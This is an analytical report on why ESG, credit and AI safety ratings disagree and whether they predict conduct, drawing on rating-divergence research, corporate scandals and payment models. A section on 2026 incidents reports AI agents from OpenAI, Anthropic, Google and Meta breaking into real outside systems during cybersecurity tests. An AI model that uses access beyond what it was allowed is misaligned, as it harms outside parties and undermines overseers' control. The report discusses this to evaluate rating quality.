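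The five companies that replied took the top five places in the ranking. They averaged 1.83, against 0.58 for the other four. Nine companies are too few to show that replying raised anyone's grade. A company that takes safety seriously is more likely both to have good practices and to describe them. The reviewers also had other reasons to mark xAI down.

Answering the survey does help a company, though, because the replies supply evidence for other indicators and "survey engagement" is itself one of the ten indicators on information sharing. If a reviewer weighted those ten equally, the survey would make up a tenth of one of the six domains, or one sixtieth of the overall score. The difference between an A and an F on it would be only about 0.07 points, but Z.ai, which replied, finished just 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not. The indicator is a defensible measure of openness, but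 it makes the Index partly a measure of cooperation with the Institute.

The Institute also cannot check most of what companies tell it. It says it must assume official reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation given the stakes. The 2026 survey made one modest improvement by asking whether a company's outside testers had financial, governance or commercial ties to it, but the companies supply those answers too.

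Secrecy also limits what the Index can cover. The Institute considers protecting models from theft critical, but it does not grade how much companies invest in this because they rarely disclose it. It looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks that their models create. Where a company publishes little, the Institute finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety practice. The drinks rival's missing injury figure raised the same problem, but far more is at stake here.

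Reviewers used outside information to fill at least some of these gaps. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai have published no full safety framework, and the Institute attributes their ratings largely to the regulations they face in China. Like the industry-average rule, this credits a company with what is normal around it. The approach is more generous than a zero and may be fairer, since China's system relies less on voluntary public documents. But readers learn little about how the three companies differ.

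AI safety ratings favour companies that publish a lot about safety, whatever their headcount. Anthropic came first although it is far smaller than Google, Meta or Alibaba, so the advantage of size does not carry over to AI in the same form.

The Index has an important advantage over CDP because outsiders can test many AI models themselves. Benchmark results make up four of its nine indicators on current harms. In that domain Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C-, while Meta, which finished above both overall, received a D-. The other five indicators may explain part of the difference, but the contrast suggests that the ranking depends on how much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

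The Institute could show how much missing evidence affects its grades by publishing two scores for each company, one that counts it as failure and one that leaves it out. Anthropic's two scores would probably be close. A wide gap for Mistral or DeepSeek would mean that much of the company's low grade came from the reviewers lacking evidence.

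## Why do raters disagree about the same company?

The drinks company and its smaller rival swapped places in the ranking depending on how a rater filled one gap in the data. Raters make many such choices, and they rarely make the same ones. Researchers call the resulting disagreement about a company rating divergence. It affects investors who have bought only one rating, and managers, who may raise their company's score with one rater and see no change with another.

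### How far apart the ratings are

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022), the best-known measurement of this disagreement, compares the scores that six raters gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The raters were Sustainalytics, Moody's, S&P Global, Refinitiv, MSCI and KLD, an older American rating that academics have used heavily and that MSCI has owned since 2010.

A correlation of 1 means two raters' scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no such relationship. Across the fifteen pairs of raters, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. At 0.54, one rating accounts for about 29% of the variation in another. Agreement was closest on environmental matters (0.53 on average) and weakest on governance (0.30).

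Credit ratings agree far more closely than ESG ratings. Berg and colleagues calculated a correlation of about 0.99 between Moody's and S&P's grades for the same borrowers, using data from a 1998 study and converting the letter grades to numbers. Credit raters all estimate roughly the same thing, the chance of default, from accounts that companies prepare under mature common rules. ESG has no agreed definition, and companies have wide discretion over what they report. The close agreement between credit raters doesn't prove they are right, because they could share the same mistake.

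The differences are large enough to change what an investor buys. In an earlier draft, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2020) found that only 15 companies, including BMW, Diageo and SAP, were in the top fifth of all six raters, though each rater's top fifth held 184 companies. All six put the same 23 companies in their bottom fifth. The ratings are still far from random, because six raters choosing at random would be unlikely to agree on even one company.

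Many accounts of this research, such as MIT Sloan's *Why ESG ratings vary so widely*, give an average correlation of 0.61 instead of 0.54. The 0.61 comes from the first version of the study, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2019), which covered 823 companies and only five raters. It left out MSCI, whose data the team had not finished processing. MSCI turned out to agree with the others less than most raters did. In the 2020 draft, the ten pairs of raters without MSCI have an average correlation of 0.59, and the five pairs with it average 0.43.

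Chatterji, Durand and colleagues had already found low agreement between raters in *Do Ratings of Firms Converge?* (2016). Raters could disagree because they define responsible conduct differently or because they measure the same conduct inconsistently. Agreement stayed low even after the researchers adjusted for differences in definition, so both causes seemed to play a part. But the researchers had only a small share of the raters' underlying indicators and could not tell how much each cause contributed.

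### Splitting a gap between two ratings

Berg and colleagues had all 709 indicators behind the six ratings, so they could divide the disagreement into three parts. Scope divergence arises when one rater covers a subject, such as lobbying, that another ignores. Measurement divergence arises when raters cover the same subject but score it differently. One may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits from employees. Weight divergence arises when raters give the same subject different importance in the overall score.

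Suppose two raters score a technology company out of 100.

| Category | Rater A's score | Rater A's weight | Rater B's score | Rater B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 80 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.4 |
| Governance | 60 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.4 |
| Privacy | 40 | 0.2 | Not covered | None |
| Supply chain | Not covered | None | 30 | 0.2 |
| Overall | 66 | | 50 | |

The gap is 16 points. The formula divides it as follows, where Σ means "add up over the categories":

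gap = scope + measurement + weights

scope = Σ (A's score × A's weight) for categories only A covers − Σ (B's score × B's weight) for categories only B covers

measurement = Σ (A's score − B's score) × common weight, for shared categories

weights = Σ [A's score × (A's weight − common weight) − B's score × (B's weight − common weight)], for shared categories

The scope part is 40 × 0.2 − 30 × 0.2 = 2 points. The simplest common weights are the averages of the two raters' weights, 0.45 for testing and 0.35 for governance. The measurement part is then 30 × 0.45 = 13.5 points, all from testing, because the governance scores are equal. The weights part is the difference between A's contribution, 80 × 0.05 − 60 × 0.05 = 1, and B's, −50 × 0.05 + 60 × 0.05 = 0.5, which is 0.5 points. The three parts add up to 16 points.

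The two raters' disagreement is therefore almost entirely about how good the company's testing is. If B adopted A's weights for the shared categories, its overall score would fall to 49 and the gap would widen to 17. If B instead accepted A's score for testing, the gap would shrink to 4.

The choice of common weights affects the result slightly. With A's weights as the common ones, measurement accounts for 15 points and weights for −1. With B's, measurement accounts for 12 points and weights for 2. Berg and colleagues avoid choosing either set by estimating common weights from both raters' scores.

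They also had to reconstruct the raters' methods before they could apply the formula. They sorted the 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water, corruption and product safety, and averaged the indicators within each category. Then they used a regression to estimate the weights that best reproduced each rater's overall score. The reconstructed ratings explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in the real ones. MSCI's ratings were the hardest to reproduce, apparently because MSCI uses different weights for each industry.

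The 2020 draft applies the method to Barrick Gold, a Canadian mining company. Refinitiv rated Barrick 0.52 standard deviations above the average company, and KLD rated it 1.10 below. The reconstructed ratings differ by 1.60, of which scope accounts for 0.41, measurement for 0.77 and weights for 0.42. Disagreement over how Barrick paid its executives accounts for about a third of the whole gap.

### What the split shows

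Across all pairs of raters, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for 6%. Agreeing on how much each subject should count would therefore do little by itself to reduce disagreement. In the 2020 draft, applying a common scope and common weights to all the raters raised the average correlation only from 0.54 to 0.63.

KLD and MSCI belong to the same company and probably share much of their data, which would explain why measurement accounts for only 17% of their disagreement. Their ratings still correlate at just 0.53 because they cover different subjects. MSCI is the only rater that explicitly scores exposure to risk, so scope accounts for more of its disagreement with the others.

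The exact percentages have varied, though weights came last each time. The 2019 version put measurement at 53%, scope at 44% and weights at 3%, while MIT Sloan's article on that early work gave 50.1%, 36.7% and 13.2%. Measurement also came first when the analysis was repeated with 2017 data, but scope was just as important as measurement under a different statistical method.

The boundary between scope and measurement also depends on how broad the categories are. The water category, for example, includes Refinitiv's indicators for water use, recycling and discharge, S&P Global's for water-related risks, and MSCI's for the management of water stress. The average correlation between raters on water was 0.36, and S&P Global's and Refinitiv's scores were essentially uncorrelated (−0.02). The drinks company's 8 out of 10 for its own water risk and its 2 for the harm to villagers would both fall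 into this category, so the formula would count the analysts' disagreement as measurement, although they were answering different questions.

Berg and colleagues acknowledge that their breakdown depends on how they group indicators. If they had matched only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap between the raters and counted all the disagreement as scope. When they used 26 broader categories from SASB, the American reporting standards, measurement's share rose from 56% to 60%. Some of the 56% they attribute to measurement probably reflects differences in what the raters meant to measure.

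Differences of opinion can't explain all of the disagreement, because raters also disagreed about simple public facts. Two raters recorded whether a company had signed up to the UN Global Compact, a voluntary code of conduct, and their correlation was 0.92. But whether the same person serves as chief executive and chair of the board is just as easy to look up, and there the correlation was only 0.59. On indigenous rights and lobbying, some pairs of raters had negative correlations, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

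A rater's choice of comparison group can also create disagreement, an effect that *Peer Group Matters* (2026) examines. MSCI's formula can turn the same average score into an A in one industry and a B in another. Two raters who graded this way could therefore disagree on identical evidence because they assigned the company to different industries.

### The rater effect

Berg and colleagues found that measurement errors in ratings are not random, so an investor cannot count on averaging them away by buying several ratings. A company that got a good score from a rater in one category tended to get good scores from the same rater in others. They call this the rater effect, and psychologists know it as the halo effect. The company alone explained 22% of the variation in category scores. The combination of company and rater explained 38%, so the rater's general view of a company added about 16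 percentage points.

One explanation for this halo effect is that many raters assign analysts to companies rather than to subjects, so an analyst who admires a company's climate policy may read its labour record charitably. S&P Global suggested another cause to Berg and colleagues. Some raters will not give a good score on an indicator unless the company answers the matching question, so a company that skips much of a questionnaire loses points on many subjects at once. The halo effect would then partly reflect how fully companies answer questionnaires. Berg and colleagues could not determine how much each cause contributed.

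Either cause would make an overall score less useful. A tenth of the categories in S&P Global's rating explained 75% of the variation in the final score, so the remaining categories added less independent information than their number suggests. For MSCI, the 2020 draft found that a tenth of the categories explained only 13%.

### More disclosure and rewritten scores

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi found in *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2022) that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. The same held when the researchers followed individual companies over time, and when they looked at countries that had made ESG reporting compulsory. The evidence from compulsory reporting matters more, because companies did not choose when the law would change.

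Disclosure gives raters more to interpret. If the drinks company publishes nothing about injuries, several raters may fill the gap with the same industry average and so agree without knowing the company's record. Once it reports twelve injuries, one rater may compare that with last year's figure, another may divide it by the number of employees, and a third may count only deaths. Christensen and colleagues found that raters disagreed more about results, such as injuries or emissions, than about policies, and that disclosure increased disagreement more for results than for policies. Policies are easier to agree on because a rater can often just check whether one exists.

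The finding undermines the hope that reporting rules alone will bring ratings together, but it does not justify secrecy. Raters who agree because none of them has any evidence are not more accurate, and outsiders can at least investigate a disagreement over published figures. Disagreement may also harm companies. Christensen and colleagues found that those with more disputed ratings had more volatile share prices and were less likely to raise outside finance.

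A rater can also disagree with its own past scores. In *Is History Repeating Itself?*, Berg, Fabisik and Sautner compared different downloads of Refinitiv's historical ratings and found widespread, ongoing changes to scores for past years. The changes moved companies between the high-rated and low-rated groups. In the rewritten data, companies with higher scores had earned better stock returns, but the original data showed no such link.

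A rater may have good reason to recalculate old scores, since a consistent method lets users compare years. But an investor who tests a strategy on the revised scores is using information that nobody had at the time. A rater can avoid this by keeping the original scores available alongside the new ones.

### When disagreement is useful

*The Market for ESG Ratings* (Azarmsa and Shapiro 2026, *Journal of Finance*) argues that low agreement between raters can be a sign of a healthy market, though most of this research treats it as a problem. If one rater studies only a company's water use and another only its treatment of workers, their scores may be largely unrelated, but an investor who buys both will learn more than from two raters who study the same thing.

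They argue from a mathematical model in which an investor is considering a project that is certain to make a profit but may perform well or badly in two ESG categories. The investor cares about both categories and would not invest without some evidence about them. Two raters decide how to divide their effort between the categories, then compete to sell their findings to the investor. The more effort a rater puts into a category, the more likely it is to recognise good performance there. Bad performance never receives a high rating.

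Two raters can recognise more good performance by specialising in different categories than by both covering the same ones. In a hypothetical example with two categories, suppose that a rater who concentrates on one recognises good performance there 80% of the time, and that a rater who divides its effort recognises it 40% of the time in each. Two specialists, one per category, would recognise good performance in each category 80% of the time. Two generalists would do so only 64% of the time if their misses were unrelated, because they would sometimes both recognise the same good performance. Investors would learn less from the generalists' ratings, even though those ratings would agree more often.

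Competition can still push both raters to generalise. If good news about one category is enough for the investor to go ahead, each rater can charge for what it adds, and the raters specialise. If the investor needs good news about both categories, one specialist's rating is useless without the other's, so a specialist has little bargaining power over price. A rater that covers both categories can sell its rating alone. When investors care strongly enough about ESG, both raters therefore generalise, and the market produces less information just when investors value it most. At moderate levels of concern, either outcome is possible in the model.

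Greenwashing has a similar effect in the model. If companies can make themselves look better than they are, investors demand good news in more categories before they trust any of it, so raters spread their effort across them.

The conclusion assumes that raters report their findings honestly, that they sell a separate rating for each category instead of only an overall grade, that the two categories are unrelated, and that the investor pays, not the company. These conditions roughly hold for a large fund that buys several ratings and uses the detailed scores, which Azarmsa and Shapiro say large investors do. They don't hold for a saver who sees one letter grade on a fund's website, and a specialist's high mark for water would mislead that saver if it appeared as a verdict on the whole company.

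In the model, a category rating reflects performance in that category. But evidence from Berg and colleagues suggests that a rater's general opinion of a company often influences its ratings in individual categories, which is known as the rater effect.

The argument best fits the 38% of disagreement that comes from scope. In an extension of the model, Azarmsa and Shapiro find that it can also be efficient for raters to use different data on the same subject. The model does not cover weights. In a summary for the Harvard corporate governance forum, they accept that some disagreement is noise, and say that the reasons for disagreement are more informative than its size.

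The two groups of researchers agree more about standardisation than their findings might suggest. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standard ESG ratings because they would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate. Both groups want raters to explain more clearly what they measure and how. Azarmsa and Shapiro warn against going much further, while Berg and colleagues would also consider requiring raters to sort their data into common categories, so that investors could see where two ratings differ.

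### Three AI scorecards compared

Three scorecards rate Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI: the AI Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers publish about their models. The table shows how each scorecard ranks these five, omitting other companies.

| Company | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 | Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 |
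|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Google | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The AI Safety Index, SaferAI and the Transparency Index all put Anthropic first and xAI last. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the companies, is 0.9 between the AI Safety Index and each of the others, and 0.7 between SaferAI and the Transparency Index. These correlations are much higher than those between ESG ratings, but five companies are too few to conclude much from, and the AI Safety Index takes some of its indicators from SaferAI.

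OpenAI's and Google's positions differ between the two indices mostly because the indices cover different things. The Transparency Index gives credit for information about training data, computing power and how people use a model, much of which the AI Safety Index does not grade. The Transparency Index does not assess whether a company's plan for controlling very powerful systems would work. A company can therefore be open about a product but have weak safety plans, or the reverse.

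The difference is sharper for DeepSeek, a Chinese company that finished close to Meta in the middle of the 2025 Transparency Index but eighth of nine in the AI Safety Index. It earns credit for openness by publishing detailed technical papers and letting anyone download its models. SaferAI does not rate it because it has no safety framework. These results would seem contradictory to readers who treat all three ratings as general verdicts on responsibility, but each measures something different.

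SaferAI placed Meta above Google, and differences in scope do not explain why. SaferAI covers only safety frameworks, one of the Institute's six domains, but in that domain the Institute gave Google a C and Meta a C-. Timing does not obviously explain the disagreement either, since Meta published a fuller framework between the two assessments and might have been expected to gain on Google. Only a couple of percentage points separated the two companies in SaferAI's ratings, so the most likely explanation is that different judges read similar documents slightly differently, which Berg and colleagues call measurement divergence.

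The Institute's own reviewers probably disagree in this way too, but the averages don't show it. The Institute assigns reviewers to domains rather than companies, which removes one likely cause of the rater effect. But a reviewer who grades several domains could still let an impression of a company from one domain affect their grades in the next. Readers could check for this if the Institute published the individual grades without the reviewers' names.

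## Do high scores predict good conduct?

Raters can agree with one another and all be wrong, so testing a score means comparing it with how the company behaved. Critics of ratings usually do this with scandals, and four cases come up often.

### Four scandals

On 11 September 2015 Volkswagen (2015) announced that it was again the most sustainable car maker in the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices. The investment firm RobecoSAM chose companies for these indices using the questionnaire that S&P Global now runs. RobecoSAM gave Volkswagen 91 out of 100, the highest score among 33 automotive companies, with full marks for compliance, anti-corruption and climate strategy.

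Seven days later the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of breaking the Clean Air Act. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in the company's diesel cars turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. The affected models went back to 2009, so Volkswagen was already cheating when RobecoSAM ranked it first in 2013. Missing years of existing misconduct is a worse failure for a rating agency than not predicting it.

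The news triggered a review, and on 29 September the index committee announced that it would remove Volkswagen from all the Dow Jones sustainability indices from 6 October (Mondo Visione, *Volkswagen AG To Be Removed From The Dow Jones Sustainability Indices*, 2015). Volkswagen's own *Sustainability ratings* lists seven raters that downgraded the company significantly, including MSCI and Sustainalytics. CDP still gave it an A- in 2018, because CDP's climate score concerns greenhouse gases and the fraud involved a different pollutant.

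Boohoo, a British online fashion retailer, was also rated highly before its scandal. In June 2020 MSCI reaffirmed the company's AA rating, the second-highest of seven grades. According to the Credit Rating Research Initiative's *Boohoo Brings Criticism of ESG Rating Agencies Back to the Fore* (2020), this put Boohoo in the top 15% of fashion retailers, and nine ESG raters had flagged no controversial practices there. Powell's *Boohoo teaches ESG investors a lesson* (2020) notes that MSCI had scored the company far above the industry average on labour standards in its supply chain.

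On 5 July the Sunday Times reported that workers at a Leicester factory supplying Boohoo earned as little as £3.50 an hour, well under half the legal minimum for most adults. Boohoo's shares lost about half their value, and the company commissioned a review from the barrister Alison Levitt. In her *Independent Review into the boohoo Group PLC's Leicester supply chain* (Levitt, 2020), she found that the allegations were substantially true but found no evidence that the company itself had committed a crime. She concluded that Boohoo had neglected conditions in Leicester because it saw them as "a lower priority than matters which directly affected the company". A rating of financial materiality similarly gives priority to issues that affect a company's finances.

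Wirecard, a German payments company, went bankrupt with an invented €1.9 billion on its books. Moody's first rated it in August 2019, according to BIIA, a trade association for business information firms. It gave Wirecard Baa3, the lowest investment grade, months after the Financial Times had published allegations of accounting fraud. Moody's put the rating under review on 2 June 2020 and cut it by six steps to B3 on 19 June, after the auditor had failed to find evidence that the money existed. Moody's (2020) acknowledged that the cash had been a key strength behind the earlier grade. Moody's withdrew the ratings on 22 June for lack of adequate information, according to Fortune (2020), and Wirecard filed for insolvency on 25 June.

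ESG raters disagreed about Wirecard. MSCI and Sustainalytics gave it median ratings, according to a Financial Times column summarised in Better Society's *How does measurement measure up?*. CGLytics, which sells data on company boards, raised its score for the effectiveness of Wirecard's board from 78 in December 2019 to 82 in June 2020, the month the company collapsed.

One rater had given Wirecard a low score before its insolvency. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Wirecard's Chronically Low ESG Scores Reflected Governance Challenges* (2020) gives the company's score that spring as 10 out of 100, with 4 out of 100 for governance, and adds that Wirecard had never qualified for an S&P ESG index. S&P published this two weeks after the insolvency, when it had good reason to publicize the low score. The governance score came mainly from weak results on privacy protection, crisis management and codes of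 conduct. None of these has much to do with whether a bank balance is real, so the rater may have scored Wirecard low for reasons largely unrelated to the fraud.

Enron is the oldest and most notorious case. In October 2001 the American energy trader announced a quarterly loss of $618 million, and regulators began investigating its accounts. Moody's, S&P and Fitch all kept its debt at investment grade until 28 November, when a rival company abandoned a rescue merger. Enron filed for bankruptcy four days after the downgrades. The agencies said Enron had lied to them. An earlier downgrade could also have caused the bankruptcy itself, because some of Enron's contracts required it to repay debts early if it lost its investment grade.

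### Why scandals cannot settle the question

Critics chose all four cases after the event, because a high score beside a scandal makes a good story. Badly rated companies that get caught and well-rated ones that behave well rarely make the news. Euromoney's *What's wrong with ESG ratings?* fairly defends the raters on Wirecard, arguing that fraud is hard to spot and that many of them had flagged the allegations in their separate assessments of controversies, but it finds the Boohoo case harder to excuse.

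Serious scandals are also rare. Klement estimates in *The impact of ESG scandals* that they affect about one company in 200. At that rate, 20 companies would have a scandal in a group of 4,000, half with high scores and half with low ones. The table shows how those 20 might be split between high and low scorers.

| Quality of the rating | Scandals among 2,000 high scorers | Scandals among 2,000 low scorers |
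|---|---|---|
| Useful | 5 | 15 |
| Worthless | 10 | 10 |
| Misleading | 15 | 5 |

A critic can find five embarrassing stories about high scorers in every row, including the one where the rating works well. Only a comparison of the two columns distinguishes the useful rating from the others. Its high scorers have scandals at a rate of 0.25%, and its low scorers at 0.75%. Even that comparison is weak evidence, because with so few scandals a worthless rating would produce a split at least as uneven as 5 to 15, in either direction, about one time in 24.

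Researchers prefer to study misconduct that is common enough to measure, such as labour law violations or tons of toxic waste. They need the originally published scores, since Refinitiv and other raters have rewritten old ones. They also have to adjust for size and industry, because a company with 200 factories is likely to get more fines than a company with two, even if it runs them just as carefully.

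Credit rating agencies have compared their ratings with later defaults for decades and publish the results. In S&P's long-run figures, roughly 1% of companies with an investment-grade rating default within five years, against roughly 15% of those rated lower. The agencies badly misjudged Enron and Wirecard, but they usually rank companies correctly by default risk. They did far worse with the mortgage securities they rated AAA before 2008.

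### What the comparisons found

Tayan and his co-authors note that ESG raters rarely offer systematic evidence for their claims, so most of the evidence comes from academics.

*How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2009) tested KLD's environmental ratings, which recorded "strengths", such as a pollution-prevention programme, separately from "concerns", such as large fines or heavy toxic emissions. The study compared both kinds of mark with the later pollution and regulatory violations of several hundred large American companies.

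KLD's "concerns" summarized a company's past conduct fairly well. Companies with more concerns also went on to pollute slightly more and break slightly more rules, a small but statistically significant effect. KLD's "strengths" predicted neither pollution nor violations. Many academics used to subtract a company's concerns from its strengths to get one net score, which mixed informative data with uninformative data. KLD could also have made better use of information that was already public.

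*Do ESG Funds Make Stakeholder-Friendly Investments?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2022) compares the holdings of 147 American funds sold as ESG funds with those of 2,428 other funds between 2010 and 2018. It matches each ESG fund with ordinary funds that the same firm managed in the same year. The companies in the ESG funds had worse records of compliance with labour and environmental law, and emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue. Their ESG scores were correlated with how much they disclosed voluntarily, but not with how well they complied. Tayan adds that companies did not improve their compliance after ESG funds bought their shares.

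Fund managers choose shares for many reasons besides ratings, so the comparison between funds tests the ratings only indirectly. The finding about disclosure concerns the ratings directly, and it fits a pattern in MSCI's upgrades. The investment firm D. E. Shaw, whose work Tayan summarises, found that MSCI's scores for the thousand largest American companies rose 18% between 2015 and 2021. Companies that began disclosing more were significantly more likely to get an upgrade, whether or not their performance had changed.

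Serafeim and Yoon, in *Stock Price Reactions to ESG News*, found that the average of several raters' scores predicted whether later ESG news about a company would be good or bad. The prediction was weaker when the raters disagreed, so an investor with access to several ratings can use how closely they match to judge how much to rely on the average.

MSCI would object to judging its ratings by violations, since it claims only to measure resilience to financial risk. The evidence for that narrower claim is mixed. Dunn, Fitzgibbons and Pomorski (2018) found that the shares of companies with MSCI's lowest ratings were up to 15% more volatile than those of companies with the highest, and that the ratings might modestly predict future risk. But Demers and colleagues found no sign that ESG ratings predicted which companies would hold up when share prices crashed at the start of the Covid pandemic.

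### Past harm against stated policy

KLD's concerns predicted conduct better than its strengths because a concern usually records damage, while a strength often records a programme. Boohoo's history also suggests that past problems help predict later ones. Stuart, a sustainability consultant, recalls in a commentary for Reuters Events that Channel 4 had broadcast a documentary about labour practices in the company's supply chain in 2017 and that the Financial Times had investigated them in 2018. A committee of the UK Parliament had raised concerns with the company in 2019.

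Raters and investors who gave weight to this record did better at spotting the risk at Boohoo. RepRisk (2020), which scores companies on reported incidents and ignores their policies, moved Boohoo into its medium-risk category on 30 June 2020, when a campaign group criticised conditions in Leicester. The Sunday Times story appeared five days later. Fidelity International, a fund manager, had given the company its second-lowest rating in 2019 because of the earlier allegations, though this is Fidelity's own account, given after the scandal broke.

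The quality of an incident record depends on the people who look for incidents. RepRisk rated Wirecard a medium risk too, despite years of press reports. Volkswagen's fraud left almost no trace in public records until 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University reported that diesel cars they had tested on the road emitted far more than the laboratory tests had shown. No questionnaire would have uncovered the fraud, because finding it required measuring the exhaust.

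### The AI incidents of 2026

The AI Safety Index's scores could be checked against companies' conduct within weeks of its evidence cut-off on 3 June 2026. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation in August. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it judged that the models had behaved recklessly.

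None of the Index's 37 indicators specifically measures whether a company seals off the systems in which it tests its models. The closest, "risk treatment", covers containment along with several other precautions. It belongs to the safety frameworks domain, where Anthropic received a B- and OpenAI a C+. An indicator on monitoring and controlling models inside the company belongs to the existential safety domain, where both received a D+. Reviewers could not have found a faulty network setting at either company by reading published documents.

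The Index may even have given credit for the activity that went wrong. OpenAI led the risk assessment domain because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with more outside testers. The Future of Life Institute also praised Anthropic for strong "elicitation", which means pushing a model to show everything it can do. Both are good practice, but a more realistic hacking test can do more damage if it is not contained. The nearest thing to a warning was a recommendation that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before, not after, using models widely inside the company. This was good advice, but it concerned a wider problem than test environments.

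The Index's grades were a better guide than its ranking. Volkswagen had 91 points out of 100 when it was caught, whereas neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had scored above a C+ overall. Those low grades correctly suggested that the companies did not have their risks under control. But the ranking was badly misleading about which companies were least likely to have such an incident, since Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second. Google and Meta, which came third and fourth, also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

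This may not belong in the "misleading" row of the table, though it seems to fit there. The top four companies include those with the most capable models, which are the most likely to succeed in breaking into anything. These companies also test their models for hacking ability and have admitted what happened. A lower-ranked company with no reported incident may have run safer tests, had weaker models, run no such tests, or kept an incident quiet.

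A fair test would compare each company's incidents with the number of hacking tests it runs, using mandatory reports. It would also need years of data, because grading nine companies twice a year yields only 18 observations a year, most of them on the same firms.

The Institute could act on the KLD result sooner. Its indicator on major safety incidents records harm rather than policy. If a reviewer weighted the nine indicators on current harms equally, the incidents indicator would make up one fifty-fourth of a company's overall score. Chatterji and colleagues' findings are a reason to give it more weight, but the Institute would first have to decide how to treat incidents that companies disclose themselves. If it marks these down as heavily as incidents that outsiders uncover, it will penalise Anthropic for disclosing its own.

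## Does it matter who pays the rater?

Moody's rated Wirecard under the issuer-pays model, in which borrowers pay for their own ratings. This has been the norm in credit for half a century. Under the alternative, subscriber-pays, investors buy the ratings they use. Borrowers want a high rating because it lowers their interest rate, while investors deciding whether to lend usually want an accurate one. Most research on whether the fee biases the rating concerns credit ratings, because defaults eventually show which ratings were too high.

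### How borrowers came to pay

John Moody sold his ratings to investors in printed manuals, and White (2009) told the US Senate that the rest of the industry began the same way. Moody's started charging borrowers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. Historians usually give several reasons for the change. Photocopiers let people read the manuals without buying them. The 1970 bankruptcy of the railway company Penn Central frightened lenders, so borrowers became willing to pay to reassure them. Financial rules also required many investors to hold rated bonds, so borrowers found it hard to do without a rating.

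For four years, Moody's charged borrowers while S&P charged investors, and both graded many of the same bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' grades on corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's grades were lower than Moody's until July 1974, when S&P began charging borrowers, and after that the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the change, because it would have raised Moody's grades too.

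S&P's grades rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate on a bond by 0.1 percentage points, which saved a borrower $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The rise appeared only among bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade.

The pattern suggests favouritism, but S&P's earlier grades may instead have been too low because it lacked the private information that borrowers share with a rater they hire. After agencies switched to charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of investor-paid agencies. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the payer affected the grades than that the new grades were worse.

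### How shopping inflates honest grades

Fees can inflate published grades even if every analyst is honest. Suppose a bond deserves an A, and any rater is equally likely to grade it one step too high, correctly, or one step too low. If each borrower asks one rater and publishes the grade, the errors cancel out over many bonds.

Each borrower in the example might instead ask two raters for a preliminary grade, then hire the more generous one and publish only its grade. Economists call this rating shopping. The published grade is too high if at least one rater erred upwards, which happens five times in nine, and too low only if both erred downwards, which happens one time in nine. On average, published grades are therefore too high by four ninths of a step. With three raters to choose from, the average inflation is two thirds of a step. Inflation is greater where raters disagree more. If the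 errors in the example were two steps instead of one, it would double.

Investors could adjust for borrowers shopping around for better ratings if they knew how many raters each borrower had approached. But before the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform, a bank arranging a deal could pay a small fee to end its contract with a rater and keep a disappointing rating hidden.

Shopping also gives a strict rater's managers a reason to relax its standards, because the rater that most often gives the lowest grade loses the most business. Researchers call this second stage "catering", and the rater itself is at fault for it.

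### The AAA mortgage securities

Both problems were at their worst in the market for mortgage securities before 2008. Banks bought thousands of home loans, many of them "subprime" loans to people with poor credit records, and sold claims on the repayments in layers, or tranches. The bottom tranche absorbed losses first. If the top tranche made up 70% of the pool, its owners lost nothing until losses passed 30%. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, applied the same design to a pool of other debts, often including tranches of mortgage securities. The larger the AAA-rated tranche, the more the bank profited from the deal.

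Unlike an ordinary company, a CDO could be redesigned until it got the rating the bank wanted. The banks had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew the likely rating before they requested one.

The agencies also approved larger AAA tranches than their own models implied. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained one agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and compared the AAA tranche that its model implied with the one it approved. The correlation between the two was only 0.49. The agency's adjustments were upward 84% of the time, and on average the AAA tranche grew by 12.1% of the deal. Among the fifth of CDOs that came out worst, the model put 42.6% of the deal in the AAA tranche and the agency approved 69.4%. If the agency had kept to its model and its own default standards, the AAA tranches would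 have been rated BBB on average.

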